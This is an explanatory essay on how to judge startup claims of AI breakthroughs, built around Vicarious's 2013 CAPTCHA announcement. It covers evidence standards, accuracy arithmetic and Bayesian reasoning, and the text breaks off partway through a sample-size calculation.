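# Announced AGI breakthroughs and peer-reviewed results at startups with alternative approaches to AI

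## What the startups claimed and how such claims can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though companies define the term differently. In the 2010s, most work toward AGI used deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large sets of examples. Most now uses large language models, which are very large networks trained mainly on text. A few startups have tried other approaches. Numenta and Vicarious based their designs on the anatomy of the brain, VERSES AI works from a neuroscientific theory called active inference, and Sapient Intelligence builds small networks that process a problem in repeated passes. Some such companies have announced breakthroughs long before publishing results that outsiders could check, or without ever publishing them. The best-known case is Vicarious,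 which announced in October 2013 that its software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, and published its method in the journal *Science* four years later.

### Numenta and Vicarious

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld computer companies Palm and Handspring, also created a nonprofit institute to study the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain that supports perception and reasoning. He set out his theory of the neocortex in a 2004 book, *On Intelligence*. According to STVP's *Jeff Hawkins*, a biography from Stanford's entrepreneurship program, he founded Numenta in 2005 with Dileep George and Donna Dubinsky to turn that theory into a technology platform. The technology was hierarchical temporal memory, a layered model that learns patterns as they unfold over time. InternetNews's *Palm/Handspring Creators Venture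 Into The Brain* reported that the founders and their associates funded the company themselves, and that Dubinsky warned at the launch that products might take several years. The first commercial product, Grok, detected anomalies in data from corporate computer systems. This was a modest application compared with the company's mission, described in Wikipedia's *Numenta*, of understanding how the brain works and building intelligent machines on the same principles.

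George left Numenta in 2010 and founded Vicarious with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined a $40 million funding round in 2014 (The Register, *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm*, 2014). In the World Economic Forum interview *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015), Phoenix described the goal as a single system that would "eventually be generally intelligent like a human." He also said the company had the advantage of patience, because academics feel pressure to publish within about nine months of getting a grant, whereas Vicarious could plan over ten years or more. This is a sensible way to fund work that departs from standard methods, but it can leave outsiders with little except the company's word for a long time. Intrinsic, an Alphabet robotics company, bought Vicarious in 2022, and George's research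 group moved to DeepMind.

Vicarious's claim to be "brain-inspired" was about where its design ideas came from, not about simulating the brain cell by cell. *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), a company post that accompanied the *Science* paper, explains that Vicarious used findings about the visual cortex to decide what structure, or "scaffolding," a model should have before it sees any data. Its vision model, the recursive cortical network (RCN), has a built-in assumption that outlines are separate from surfaces and objects from their backgrounds. Phoenix sometimes claimed more, as when he told the World Economic Forum that Vicarious was building "a mathematical model of the human brain." Evidence that the design drew on brain research does not establish this much stronger claim.

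Both companies were going against the trend in AI. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and by early 2014 Google had bought DeepMind and Facebook had opened its own AI laboratory. Neural networks could also be called brain-inspired, since their units began as simplified models of neurons. Phoenix replied that they are "very coarse approximations of the brain" from the 1970s and 1980s, and that neuroscientists had since learned a great deal that machine learning did not use. He also criticized their data efficiency, meaning how few training examples a method needs to reach a given score. Anyone with both systems can test this by training them on the same number of examples and comparing their scores, whereas it is much less clear how to measure closeness to the brain.

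### Text CAPTCHAs and the Turing test

A text CAPTCHA is a test in which a website visitor must type a string of letters that a program has warped, crowded together or covered with clutter. To pass, a computer has to recognize each letter in many possible shapes and work out where one letter ends and the next begins. Free email services were early users because automated programs were signing up for thousands of accounts a minute.

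CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart." In Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, a human judge converses in writing with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. A CAPTCHA has the same purpose, but a computer does the judging, and one narrow task replaces the conversation. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points out that people took conversation as evidence of generality because a conversation can be about anything. Vicarious titled its announcement "Vicarious AI Passes First Turing Test: CAPTCHA." The acronym makes that title defensible, but a CAPTCHA lacks the breadth that tied Turing's test to general intelligence.

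*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, nevertheless presents a serious argument that breaking a CAPTCHA would advance AI. It defines a test as (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability greater than β. An AI problem consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answers. The problem is hard if no current program solves it with a required accuracy δ within a time limit τ, and if AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find. An (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA is an (α, β)-human executable test for which any program that passes with a probability above η can be converted into a solution to a hard AI problem.

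A program that breaks a company's CAPTCHAs has solved the problem only for a particular set of words, fonts and distortions, so it may fail on another company's. Von Ahn and colleagues described reading slightly distorted text as "a somewhat easy instance" of the problems they had in mind, and they did not suggest that a program able to do it would be generally intelligent.

Vicarious (2013) cited a convention in its press release that a CAPTCHA scheme is "broken" once a program succeeds 1% of the time. That is a reasonable standard for security, since an automated program can keep trying, but a program that meets it can still be very poor at reading. In WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017), George argued that earlier programs had exploited weaknesses in one type of CAPTCHA, which a website could fix with slight changes. If so, success across many styles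 is more informative than a high success rate on one.

### Result, method and generality

An announcement of a breakthrough usually contains three claims that call for different evidence. The 2013 press release has a clear example of each.

A result claim is a claim that a system achieves a specific score on a specific task. Vicarious wrote that its AI "achieves success rates up to 90% on modern CAPTCHAs" from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. Checking this requires a sample of the puzzles, a scoring rule and the system's answers. "Up to" means that 90% is the maximum over several CAPTCHA styles, so the average may be lower.

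A method claim is the claim that a named idea produces the system's score. George made one when he said that solving CAPTCHAs in a general way "required us to understand how the brain does it." Researchers can test such a claim by comparing the system with an existing method (a baseline) on the same task, or by removing or replacing one part of the system to see how much of the score depends on it (an ablation).

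A generality claim is a claim that a result is a step toward AGI. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who sat on Vicarious's board, said the company was "at the forefront of building the first truly intelligent machines." It is hard to say what observation would count against this. The published paper, George and colleagues' *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, states more cautiously in its abstract that data efficiency and the building of wholes from reusable parts "may be important in the path toward general artificial intelligence."

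A good result does not by itself prove the other two claims, starting with the claim that the startup's method produced it. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed the failure to identify where an improvement comes from among the field's common faults. Their example is a paper that credits a new network design for gains that came from tuning the settings of the training process. A CAPTCHA reader could likewise score well because of its brain-like structure or because its engineers worked hard on the fonts in question, and the score alone would not show which.

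Showing that a result demonstrates general intelligence is harder than confirming the result. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* argues that a system can arrive at a correct answer in many ways, and general intelligence is only one possible explanation. Testing researchers discuss the same difficulty as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Only 53.4% of the articles that introduced these benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, so the problem is not limited to startups with unusual methods.

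Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that even if one study justifies inferring B from A and another justifies inferring C from B, the two together may not justify inferring C from A.

One reason is that the two studies may use the same word for B but mean different things by it, so that the first study's conclusion is not the premise the second needs. Vicarious reasoned in two such steps, from CAPTCHA scores to a working "brain-like vision system," and from a brain-like vision system to human-level AI. Suppose neuroscientists gave excellent reasons for the second step, but had in mind a system with the full flexibility of human sight. Their reasons would not apply to a program that reads distorted letters, even though both might be called "brain-like."

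Reynolds also borrows an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that the same observations always fit several generalizations. A high score on the CAPTCHAs of 2013 fits both "reads letters however they are drawn" and "reads letters in the styles of these few companies." These descriptions imply different results only for new styles, so testing a thousand more images in the old styles would not help to choose between them.

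The separation also protects companies from unfair criticism. A system's measured score would not change even if the neuroscience behind it turned out to be mistaken or its maker's talk of AGI absurd.

### What each form of evidence lets an outsider check

A video is the weakest form of evidence in common use. It shows that something happened at least once, but not how many attempts failed or whether a person was helping. The robotics site Hizook, in *Being honest robot videos motion capture speedup rates and teleoperation*, described a video of a Stanford robot, the PR1, in which a human operator controlled the machine throughout, although viewers had no way of knowing. Audiences also tend to infer general ability on their own. According to MIT News, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that seeing a machine perform one task fools people into crediting it with a human's general competence.

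A live demonstration is better, especially if the audience chooses the inputs, because the audience then sees any failures. Euro Weekly News (2013) reported that Vicarious offered one on its website in 2013, where its algorithm solved CAPTCHAs from Google, PayPal and others. A demonstration doesn't establish the error rate, however, because visitors see only a few cases, which nobody has systematically sampled or counted.

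A preprint, a paper made public before peer review, gives outsiders their first description of the method and table of results. They can look for inconsistencies, judge whether the baselines were sensible, and try to build the system themselves, but they still have to trust the reported numbers. According to The Decoder, arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks.

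Peer review adds the judgment of specialists with no stake in the company, who can demand further experiments before publication. Reviewers seldom rerun the experiments, however, so acceptance does not show that anyone else would obtain the result. Their verdicts also vary. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same tenth of the submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The committees disagreed about acceptance for 23% of the 882 papers analyzed, compared with about 35% if decisions had been random. Repeating the review would have changed roughly half of the list of accepted papers. The experiment measured agreement about merit, not the detection of errors, and a journal such as *Science* has its own review procedures.

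Outsiders can try to reproduce a result when its code and data are released. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight whose data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%) and five of the fifteen that shared only data (33%). With so few papers, the gap is suggestive rather than precise.

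Expectations have changed a good deal since Vicarious made its announcement in 2013. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from five leading conferences and found that the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Missing code was therefore no particular reason for suspicion at the time of the announcement, but the absence of any paper was. Even when everything is released, rerunning an experiment repeats its flaws. If the developers chose an easy test or let test examples slip into the training data, the rerun will produce the same inflated score.

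A held-out test by a third party deals with much of this. The tester runs the system on examples that the developers have never seen and publishes the score. This precaution has become more important as training sets have grown, because many current models may have trained on data from the benchmarks used to evaluate them, a concern raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such a test is the strongest evidence available for a claimed result, but it does not show why the system scored as it did, which ablations can investigate, or how it would do on tasks unlike those in the test.

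The order from video to third-party test is only rough. An outsider can learn more from a preprint with working code than from a journal article without any, and a live demonstration with puzzles chosen by a hostile expert may be stronger evidence than a careless paper. The order also applies specifically to result claims. A third party could confirm a 90% score on thousands of fresh CAPTCHAs without learning whether the same software could follow a conversation or plan a journey.

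## The 2013 announcement that CAPTCHAs had been broken

Vicarious made its announcement on Monday, October 28, 2013, and Reuters and several technology sites covered it the same day. The company had nothing to sell. D. Scott Phoenix told Reuters that the aim was to take a first step toward a machine that works like a human brain, and to show that Vicarious was "the best place in the world to do artificial intelligence research," according to Begley (2013), in *Computer cracks CAPTCHAs in step toward artificial intelligence*. The announcement was thus partly promotional by his own account, though that is no reason to think it false. Begley noted that Vicarious had not submitted a paper to any journal, so the public evidence consisted of the press release, a chart, a short video and a demonstration on the company's website.

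### What the press release claimed

In the first sentence of the release, Vicarious stated that its algorithms "can now reliably solve modern CAPTCHAs," including Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used scheme of the time. The release then used a 1% success rate as the threshold for calling a CAPTCHA scheme broken. This threshold came from *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell, 2011), a Stanford study of a CAPTCHA-reading program called Decaptcha. CAPTCHA designers had set a stricter goal, that automated scripts should succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Bursztein and colleagues considered this too ambitious, since random guesses sometimes succeed, and proposed the 1% threshold instead. They required that the test images be entirely different from the training images and that there be at least 1,000 of them, so that a program could not reach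 1% by solving one easy puzzle. Vicarious did not give the size of its test set in the release or confirm that the images were new to the program.

Breaking CAPTCHAs was not unusual in 2013 by the 1% standard. Decaptcha had already beaten 13 of the 15 schemes the Stanford team tried, five of them at least half the time. In February 2012, Stanford researchers used machine vision techniques to solve more than 90% of the video puzzles from the company NuCaptcha (McCullagh, 2012, *Stanford University researchers break NuCaptcha video security*). Phoenix's statement in the release that this was "the first time this distinctively human act of perception has been achieved" is hard to reconcile with these earlier results. A high score on reCAPTCHA would have been new, because Decaptcha had failed completely only on reCAPTCHA and Google's own scheme.

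Vicarious also declared that text CAPTCHAs were no longer effective as a Turing test. Google had come close to conceding this three days earlier, on October 25. Google's *reCAPTCHA just got easier (but only if you're human)* (2013) explained that advances in AI had narrowed the gap between people and machines at reading distorted text, and that a CAPTCHA now needed more than distortion. The updated reCAPTCHA used numerals from Google Street View, which Vicarious's software could not solve, according to Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs*. This failure matters because Dileep George spoke in the release of solving CAPTCHAs "in a general way," and a person who can read warped letters can also read a photographed number without preparation. If Vicarious had claimed to solve only certain styles of puzzle, the failure would be trivial, since three days left hardly any time to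 adapt a program.

In the release, Phoenix contrasted the company's approach with "brute force," his term for IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and for deep neural networks. He described both as connecting massive computing power to massive datasets, and said Vicarious needed "relatively minuscule amounts" of each. The release doesn't give the number of training images, the amount of computation, or a neural network's results on the same puzzles. The founders were more specific with Popular Science, saying that their program needed ten examples of each letter, where other methods needed thousands, and that it ran on a laptop. This was the most interesting technical claim of the week and fairly easy to test, but the company didn't offer a comparison.

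There was even less evidence that the software worked like a brain. Phoenix told Scientific American that the neocortex consists of a single repeated circuit, and that the company's software was also made of repeated elements (Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*). Such repetition does not distinguish Vicarious from its competitors. The convolutional networks then coming to dominate image recognition also repeat one small element, a filter that they apply at every position in the image.

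The last item was an endorsement by Dustin Moskovitz, who warned against underestimating "the significance of Vicarious crossing this milestone." Moskovitz was in a position to know more than the public did, but he also had a stake in the company. His investment firm had led its $15 million funding round, announced on August 21, 2012, and he had joined the board at the same time. Good Ventures (2012) said that it would donate all its earnings to a charitable foundation, so his interest was not simply personal profit. According to the funding announcement, Vicarious had already developed a visual perception system that interpreted photographs and videos "in a manner similar to humans," a broader claim than anything in the 2013 release. Fourteen months later, Phoenix told Popular Science that the company was working on recognizing animals in photographs and was not ready to give an accuracy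 rate.

The $40 million round that Musk and Zuckerberg joined became public on March 21, 2014, when The Washington Times (2014) and others relayed a Wall Street Journal report. This was just under five months after the CAPTCHA announcement. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who has his own project, OpenCog, thought the lesson for other entrepreneurs was that a demonstration that really works "goes a long way." The second group of investors committed their money before any paper on the CAPTCHA result existed, but the dates alone don't establish what those investors saw in private or why Vicarious chose October for its announcement.

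### What "90%" measured

News reports differed from the press release's "up to 90%." Begley's story made 90% the minimum, giving success rates of "90 to 97 percent, depending on the difficulty." Popular Science gave 90% as an average, while a second article in the same magazine, *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On*, had "more than 90 percent of the time." BBC's *Captcha test 'cracked' by US firm Vicarious* reported a flat 90% on the tests used by Google, Yahoo, PayPal and Captcha.com. The Next Web's *Vicarious claims its AI software can crack up to 90% of CAPTCHAs* (2013) applied "up to" to the share of CAPTCHAs that the software could crack, which is a different quantity. Some of these differences may be careless paraphrase, but the 97% does not appear in the release, and Begley attributed the range to the company.

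It was also unclear what counted as one success. The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013) included a chart, credited to Vicarious, with a caption describing it as average recognition accuracy per character. A website rejects a CAPTCHA answer with even one wrong letter, so accuracy per puzzle can be much lower than accuracy per character. Suppose that a program reads each character correctly with probability p and that errors on different characters are independent. The probability that it reads a string of n characters correctly is then pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 6 this is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so the program fails on almost half of all six-letter puzzles. To solve 90% of them it needs p = 0.9^(1/6) ≈ 0.983, or about one misread letter in 57 instead of one in ten.

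| Characters in the puzzle | Puzzles solved at 90% accuracy per character | Accuracy per character needed to solve 90% of puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 97.4% |
| 6 | 53% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 43% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A program that misplaces the boundary between two letters will probably misread both, and a badly smudged image makes all its characters harder to read. The same number of errors affects fewer puzzles when the errors cluster. If the program fails completely on one puzzle in ten and makes no other mistakes, it scores 90% both per character and per puzzle. If no two errors fall in the same puzzle, a 10% error rate on six characters means that 60% of puzzles contain an error. A per-character score of 90% is therefore compatible with solving anywhere from 40% to 90% of six-letter puzzles, and 53% is a reasonable guess.

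By the same formula, a program can misread more than half of all letters and still meet the 1% threshold. With p = 0.46, it solves about 1% of six-letter puzzles.

The announcement was also ambiguous about any puzzles the program declined to answer. Websites usually limit the number of attempts from one internet address, so an attacker may prefer to skip hard puzzles. Bursztein and colleagues therefore recommended reporting both coverage, the share of puzzles that the program attempts, and precision, the share of its answers that are correct. A program with 50% coverage and 90% precision solves 45% of the puzzles. Vicarious's press release gave no figure for coverage, and the Kurzweil Library remarked in a footnote that both the Stanford paper and Vicarious used "accuracy" and "precision" interchangeably.

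George explained the figure once, in a reply to a critic on Google+ that a member of Numenta's mailing list copied into the thread *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'*. George wrote that it was a 90% pass rate on 10,000 CAPTCHAs that the team had downloaded from reCAPTCHA on November 5 at 11:25 a.m., and he linked to the images. This claim is much better than the one in the press release because it covers a single scheme, "pass rate" suggests whole puzzles, and the sample is ten times the minimum that Bursztein and colleagues recommended. The margin of sampling error for a sample of that size is about 0.6 percentage points either way.

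George's reply still left some questions open. He was writing in October 2013, so the November he mentioned was in 2012 or earlier, and the sample was at least eleven months old. He called it a "validation set," which in machine learning normally means examples used to compare versions of a system while it is still being adjusted. A score on such a set tends to be somewhat higher than the score on new examples, although George may have used the term loosely. He also didn't explain how the team knew the right answers. Bursztein and colleagues noted that the real CAPTCHAs they had scraped from the web came without solutions, and they relied on paid workers to label them. The Stanford paper cites estimates of 72% to 75% for human accuracy on reCAPTCHA, and Inside Science gives 87.4%. If Vicarious's answer key came from people, a good part of the remaining 10% could have been mistakes in the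 key. Most readers of the news never saw George's reply, and Vicarious did not explain publicly until 2017 that 90% was what the model could reach when optimized for a single style.

### What outside researchers asked to see

The expert reporters quoted most was Luis von Ahn, the co-inventor of the CAPTCHA. He had received as many as 50 claims of this kind over the previous decade, according to Scientific American, and he told Reuters that such stories had been appearing every six months since 2003. Von Ahn did not dispute the score, which he placed "a little on the higher end of accuracy in the breakers." But he could not check it, because the algorithm was not public, and he could not tell how much better it was than other work. He told Popular Science "I just don't know" whether the company was on the right track toward a thinking machine. A program that could describe an arbitrary picture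 would have impressed him.

Nils Nilsson, an emeritus professor at Stanford who had taught George as a doctoral student, gave the most favorable response of the academics. He took the CAPTCHA result as one test case for a broader technology and called it "probably a pretty good advance," but said he would need to know more. Chris Eliasmith, who worked on a brain model named Spaun at the University of Waterloo, was also impressed, and asked whether the program needed ten examples of a letter in total or ten for each font. If it needed ten for each font, a program that covered a hundred fonts would need a thousand examples of each letter and would lose much of its advantage over the methods that Phoenix called brute force. Popular Science emailed the founders this question but had received no answer by the time it published. Eliasmith and von Ahn both said that they had only a short video and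 could not tell from it whether the software was more brain-like than other machine learning.

George was replying to Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of deep learning, who had called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind." LeCun asked journalists not to believe startups that did not show state-of-the-art results on widely accepted benchmarks, such as the ImageNet contest. He was angry partly because, in his account, wild promises had made support for AI collapse four times in five decades, which hurt the whole field, including people who had promised nothing. He also had a stake in the dispute, since he had helped invent the methods belittled in the press release.

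Some of LeCun's objections were stronger than others. He argued that it is easy to claim success on a dataset "you cooked up yourself," because nobody else is competing on it. This is true in general, and it explains why readers could learn so little from the 90% figure alone. But Vicarious had not designed reCAPTCHA. It came from a startup that von Ahn had founded and sold to Google in 2009, and its puzzles were meant to defeat programs. Goertzel later saw the challenge's outside origin as a point in Vicarious's favor. George had also linked to the images, which weakened the objection further because a rival could now run another system on the same 10,000 puzzles. LeCun also wrote that reading strings of joined characters was no breakthrough, and pointed to a demonstration of a 20-year-old system. George answered that the letters in that demonstration were well separated. If so, it was a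 poor comparison, because crowded letters are a large part of what makes a modern CAPTCHA hard.

LeCun's remaining examples were stronger. Google and Baidu had deployed systems that recognized objects in photographs, a harder task, and Google had one that read house numbers in Street View images. The last example is awkward for Vicarious because its software had failed to read some numerals. George replied that the company's system recognized objects too, and that results on standard benchmarks would follow. He also asked whether LeCun had reacted the same way to Watson, and defended the occasional use of results "that the average person can connect with." That is a fair defense of choosing CAPTCHAs for publicity, but it does not explain why the benchmark results could not have come first.

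Members of Numenta's mailing list were building brain-inspired software themselves and had good reason to resent LeCun's tone. But one of them, Ian Danforth, called the episode a cautionary tale and wrote that their own project needed replicable results at least as good as the best available "on accepted problems and datasets." He also worried that the software's particular strengths, such as learning continuously from a stream of data, might go unnoticed until it had competed on classic problems that did not require them. A contributor who signed himself Jeff, presumably Jeff Hawkins, preferred to "under-promise and over-deliver" and was content to wait. Danforth's worry is reasonable for any unconventional approach, but it applies only weakly to Vicarious. The company said it was building a vision system, so it could have chosen among many established tests of vision.

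### Why Vicarious withheld its method

George told Scientific American that the company had chosen not to publish because papers are "very constraining," an argument for long-term planning that Phoenix later repeated to the World Economic Forum. Phoenix added that they did not want to give spammers new ideas. The Kurzweil Library reported that the company had no plan to release the software or its algorithms, and the company warned in prepared answers for the press that further news would take a few years.

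By 2017, when the method was about to appear in *Science*, Vicarious mainly cited security as its reason for not publishing earlier. In Science Friday's *I Am Not A Robot. Or Am I?* (2017), Phoenix said the company had held back to give the world "time to move on" from squiggly characters. He said publication had become much safer because Google and others had since switched to tests such as clicking on pictures of dogs or cats. George also told NPR that Google had moved away from text CAPTCHAs (Kennedy (2017)).

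There was a reasonable security case for withholding the details. By Begley's count, more than 100,000 websites relied on CAPTCHAs in 2013, and a CAPTCHA reader that ran on a laptop after training on ten examples per letter would have been very useful to spammers. Security researchers often keep the details of a flaw private until the people responsible have had a chance to fix it, and the websites did change their CAPTCHAs. Phoenix had mentioned spammers in the week of the announcement, so he did not invent the reason afterwards.

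The danger was smaller than it sounds, however. Greg Mori, a computer vision researcher at Simon Fraser University, told Reuters that spammers could already hire people at 50 cents an hour to solve seven CAPTCHAs a minute. That comes to about $1.20 per thousand. A security manager at Symantec told the BBC that the announcement gave CAPTCHA developers no cause for concern. Bursztein and colleagues at Stanford had also set a precedent in 2011 by publishing their methods, along with advice on making the puzzles harder and their success rates against schemes then in use. NBC News listed these rates as 43% for eBay, 42% for Reddit and 25% for Wikipedia. The Stanford team had not broken reCAPTCHA, though, so it had less reason to be careful than Vicarious did.

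The security reason justifies Vicarious's withholding its code and perhaps its design, but not a table of results by CAPTCHA style, the number of training images, or an answer to Eliasmith's question about fonts, none of which would have helped a spammer much. The company could also have let an outside researcher send it fresh puzzles and score the replies, without disclosing how the program worked. Publishing a score on ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet, would have posed no risk to any website. George's reason, that writing papers distracts from long-term work, better explains why the company withheld all of this. It is a respectable reason for a private company, but it gave outsiders no grounds for believing the claims in the meantime.

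### How far the announcement should have moved a reader

A reader can roughly quantify this with Bayes' rule. They start with some odds that a claim is true and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

The method claim was that the brain-like design produced the score. A reader in October 2013 might have given this a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. If the claim were true, Vicarious would very probably have issued a release like the one it did, say with a probability of 0.9. If the claim were false, and the score came from ordinary machine learning and careful engineering, the release would have been almost as likely, say 0.8, because the founders could still have believed in their theory of the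 brain and would have had the same investors and the same wish to recruit. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds to about 0.28 and the probability from 20% to 22%. These inputs are invented for illustration, and a more trusting reader would choose others, but the change in probability stays small as long as the two probabilities of a release are close together.

The result claim is better supported than the method claim. A company whose score was far below 90% would have taken a considerable risk by announcing that figure to Reuters and the BBC while running a demonstration on its own website. If the probability that such a company would make the announcement was only 0.3, against 0.9 for a company that had the score, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a reader who initially gave the claim a 50% probability should raise that to 75%. Starting at 50% is not especially generous,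 given how many text CAPTCHAs programs had already solved. That history also weakens the method claim, because it shows that conventional techniques could reach high scores too, at least on some schemes.

If an outside laboratory had removed the brain-inspired parts of the program one at a time and found that the score collapsed, that would have been a different kind of evidence. Such a result would be quite likely if the design was responsible for the score (say 0.7) and unlikely if it was not (say 0.1). The ratio of 7 would have raised the same reader's probability that the design was responsible from 20% to about 64%.

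Vicarious had a stated policy of not writing papers, so it was unlikely to publish one whether or not the method worked, though some critics took the missing paper as a sign that there was nothing to publish. If a reader puts the probability of no paper at 0.8 for a working method and 0.9 for one that did not work, and treats the missing paper as independent of the press release, the likelihood ratio is about 0.89. This cancels the small gain from the press release and returns the reader's estimate to 20%.

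## What a live demonstration can show

Around the time of the announcement, John Bohannan, a reporter for *Science*, emailed Vicarious and called its claim "unsubstantiated." The email worried the company, and Phoenix and George offered to demonstrate the software to him over Skype. This was the closest thing to an outside test that the press reported in 2013. Gizmodo's *Tech company claims “major breakthrough” in developing AI* quotes Bohannan's account.

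### Three puzzles over Skype

Bohannan sent the founders CAPTCHAs he had found online. The software solved the first, from PayPal, immediately. It failed on one in Cyrillic letters and on another with alternating black and white patches like a chessboard. Phoenix said of the Cyrillic failure, "We haven't trained our system on other languages yet."

The PayPal result is good evidence that the software worked at all. A random guess at six letters has about a 1 in 309 million chance of being right, so luck is not a realistic explanation. A more serious worry is that a hidden person typed the answers, since someone on a Skype call sees only what the other side chooses to show. But a person would probably have read the chessboard puzzle too, so the failures are some evidence that a program was doing the reading.

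How much one success proves depends on which success rates are being compared. A program that barely met the 1% standard for breaking a CAPTCHA scheme would read a given PayPal puzzle with a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.9 for a program as good as the press release suggested. The better program is therefore 90 times as likely to succeed. In 2017 Vicarious reported that a single model covering several styles read 57.1% of PayPal's puzzles. A program with a 90% success rate is only 1.6 times as likely to read a given puzzle as that model. Reading one puzzle could therefore be strong evidence that PayPal's scheme was "broken" in the technical sense, but it would provide very little evidence of how often the program succeeded.

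Phoenix's explanation of the Cyrillic failure is reasonable, since most English speakers would fail that puzzle too. The chessboard failure is harder to excuse by the company's own standard. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) say they chose text CAPTCHAs as a test because people can solve new styles without training on them. They designed RCN to represent outlines separately from surfaces because people recognize a banana in rainbow colors or a chair made of ice the first time they see one. Such a design should have handled an unfamiliar surface pattern well.

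However, the failure may have an innocent explanation. A chessboard pattern adds strong edges, which a program could mistake for parts of letters. Many CAPTCHA readers also clean up an image before reading it, and cleaning steps tuned to familiar backgrounds could have damaged this image before RCN processed it. In that case, the failure would reveal little about RCN, but the successes would also be partly due to the cleaning steps.

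### What one success in three is worth

Suppose that the software really did read 90% of puzzles and that Bohannan had drawn three at random. The probability of at most one success would be

0.1³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.028.

For a program with a true success rate of 67%, the probability would be about 0.25, nine times as high. This looks like strong evidence against the 90% figure.

Error bars give a more cautious picture if they suit such a small sample. The usual formula assumes that the average score follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and found that this formula generally understates the uncertainty. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian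 interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. They consider a third alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, too wide in practice. The table applies all four methods to Bohannan's result and to the perfect score that Vicarious might have hoped for.

| Method (95% interval) | One of three correct | Three of three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve formula | −20% to 87% | 100% to 100% |
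| Wilson | 6% to 79% | 44% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 7% to 81% | 40% to 99% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1% to 91% | 29% to 100% |

The bell-curve formula allows a negative success rate after one success in three and implies complete certainty after three in three. After one success in three, the two recommended intervals exclude a 90% success rate, but the more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval just includes it. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence, because it is compatible with a program that fails on more than half of all puzzles.

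All these figures assume that the puzzles were a random sample of those the 90% rate applied to, and Bohannan's almost certainly were not. Three random puzzles from the four sources Vicarious had named would be very unlikely to include both a Cyrillic one and a chessboard. Bohannan presumably chose them because they looked difficult or unusual. The Skype test therefore gives very little reason to doubt that the software read 90% of puzzles in some familiar style.

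A live demonstration is better evidence about breadth than about average performance. A single failure can refute a claim to read letters in every style, though not a claim about an average. George had spoken of solving CAPTCHAs "in a general way," but there are three known exceptions, counting the Street View numerals that the software also failed to read. No person can read every style either, so a fair test of breadth would give people the same unusual puzzles and compare the results.

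Measuring breadth also requires sampling different styles of puzzle, not just more puzzles. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a similar problem with reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. If the passage is easy for a model, the model will tend to do well on all of its questions, so the answers are not independent. Similarly, a thousand PayPal puzzles would measure the PayPal score quite precisely but still cover only one style.

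### How many puzzles would have been enough

The most useful question about the 90% in the 2013 press release was whether one program achieved it on every CAPTCHA style or whether it was the best result of a program adjusted to a single style. The single model that Vicarious described in 2017 read 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs. A test that required the same program to read every style, and could distinguish 90% from 67%, would have answered this question.

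A formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the number of puzzles that such a test needs:

N ≥ [(z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

Here p₀ is the error rate if the company's claim is true (0.10), p₁ is the error rate if the true success rate is 67% (0.33), and δ is the difference between them (0.23). The two z values depend on how much risk the tester accepts. A 5% risk of rejecting a true claim of 90% gives 1.645, and a 10% risk of failing to catch a 67% program gives 1.282. Then

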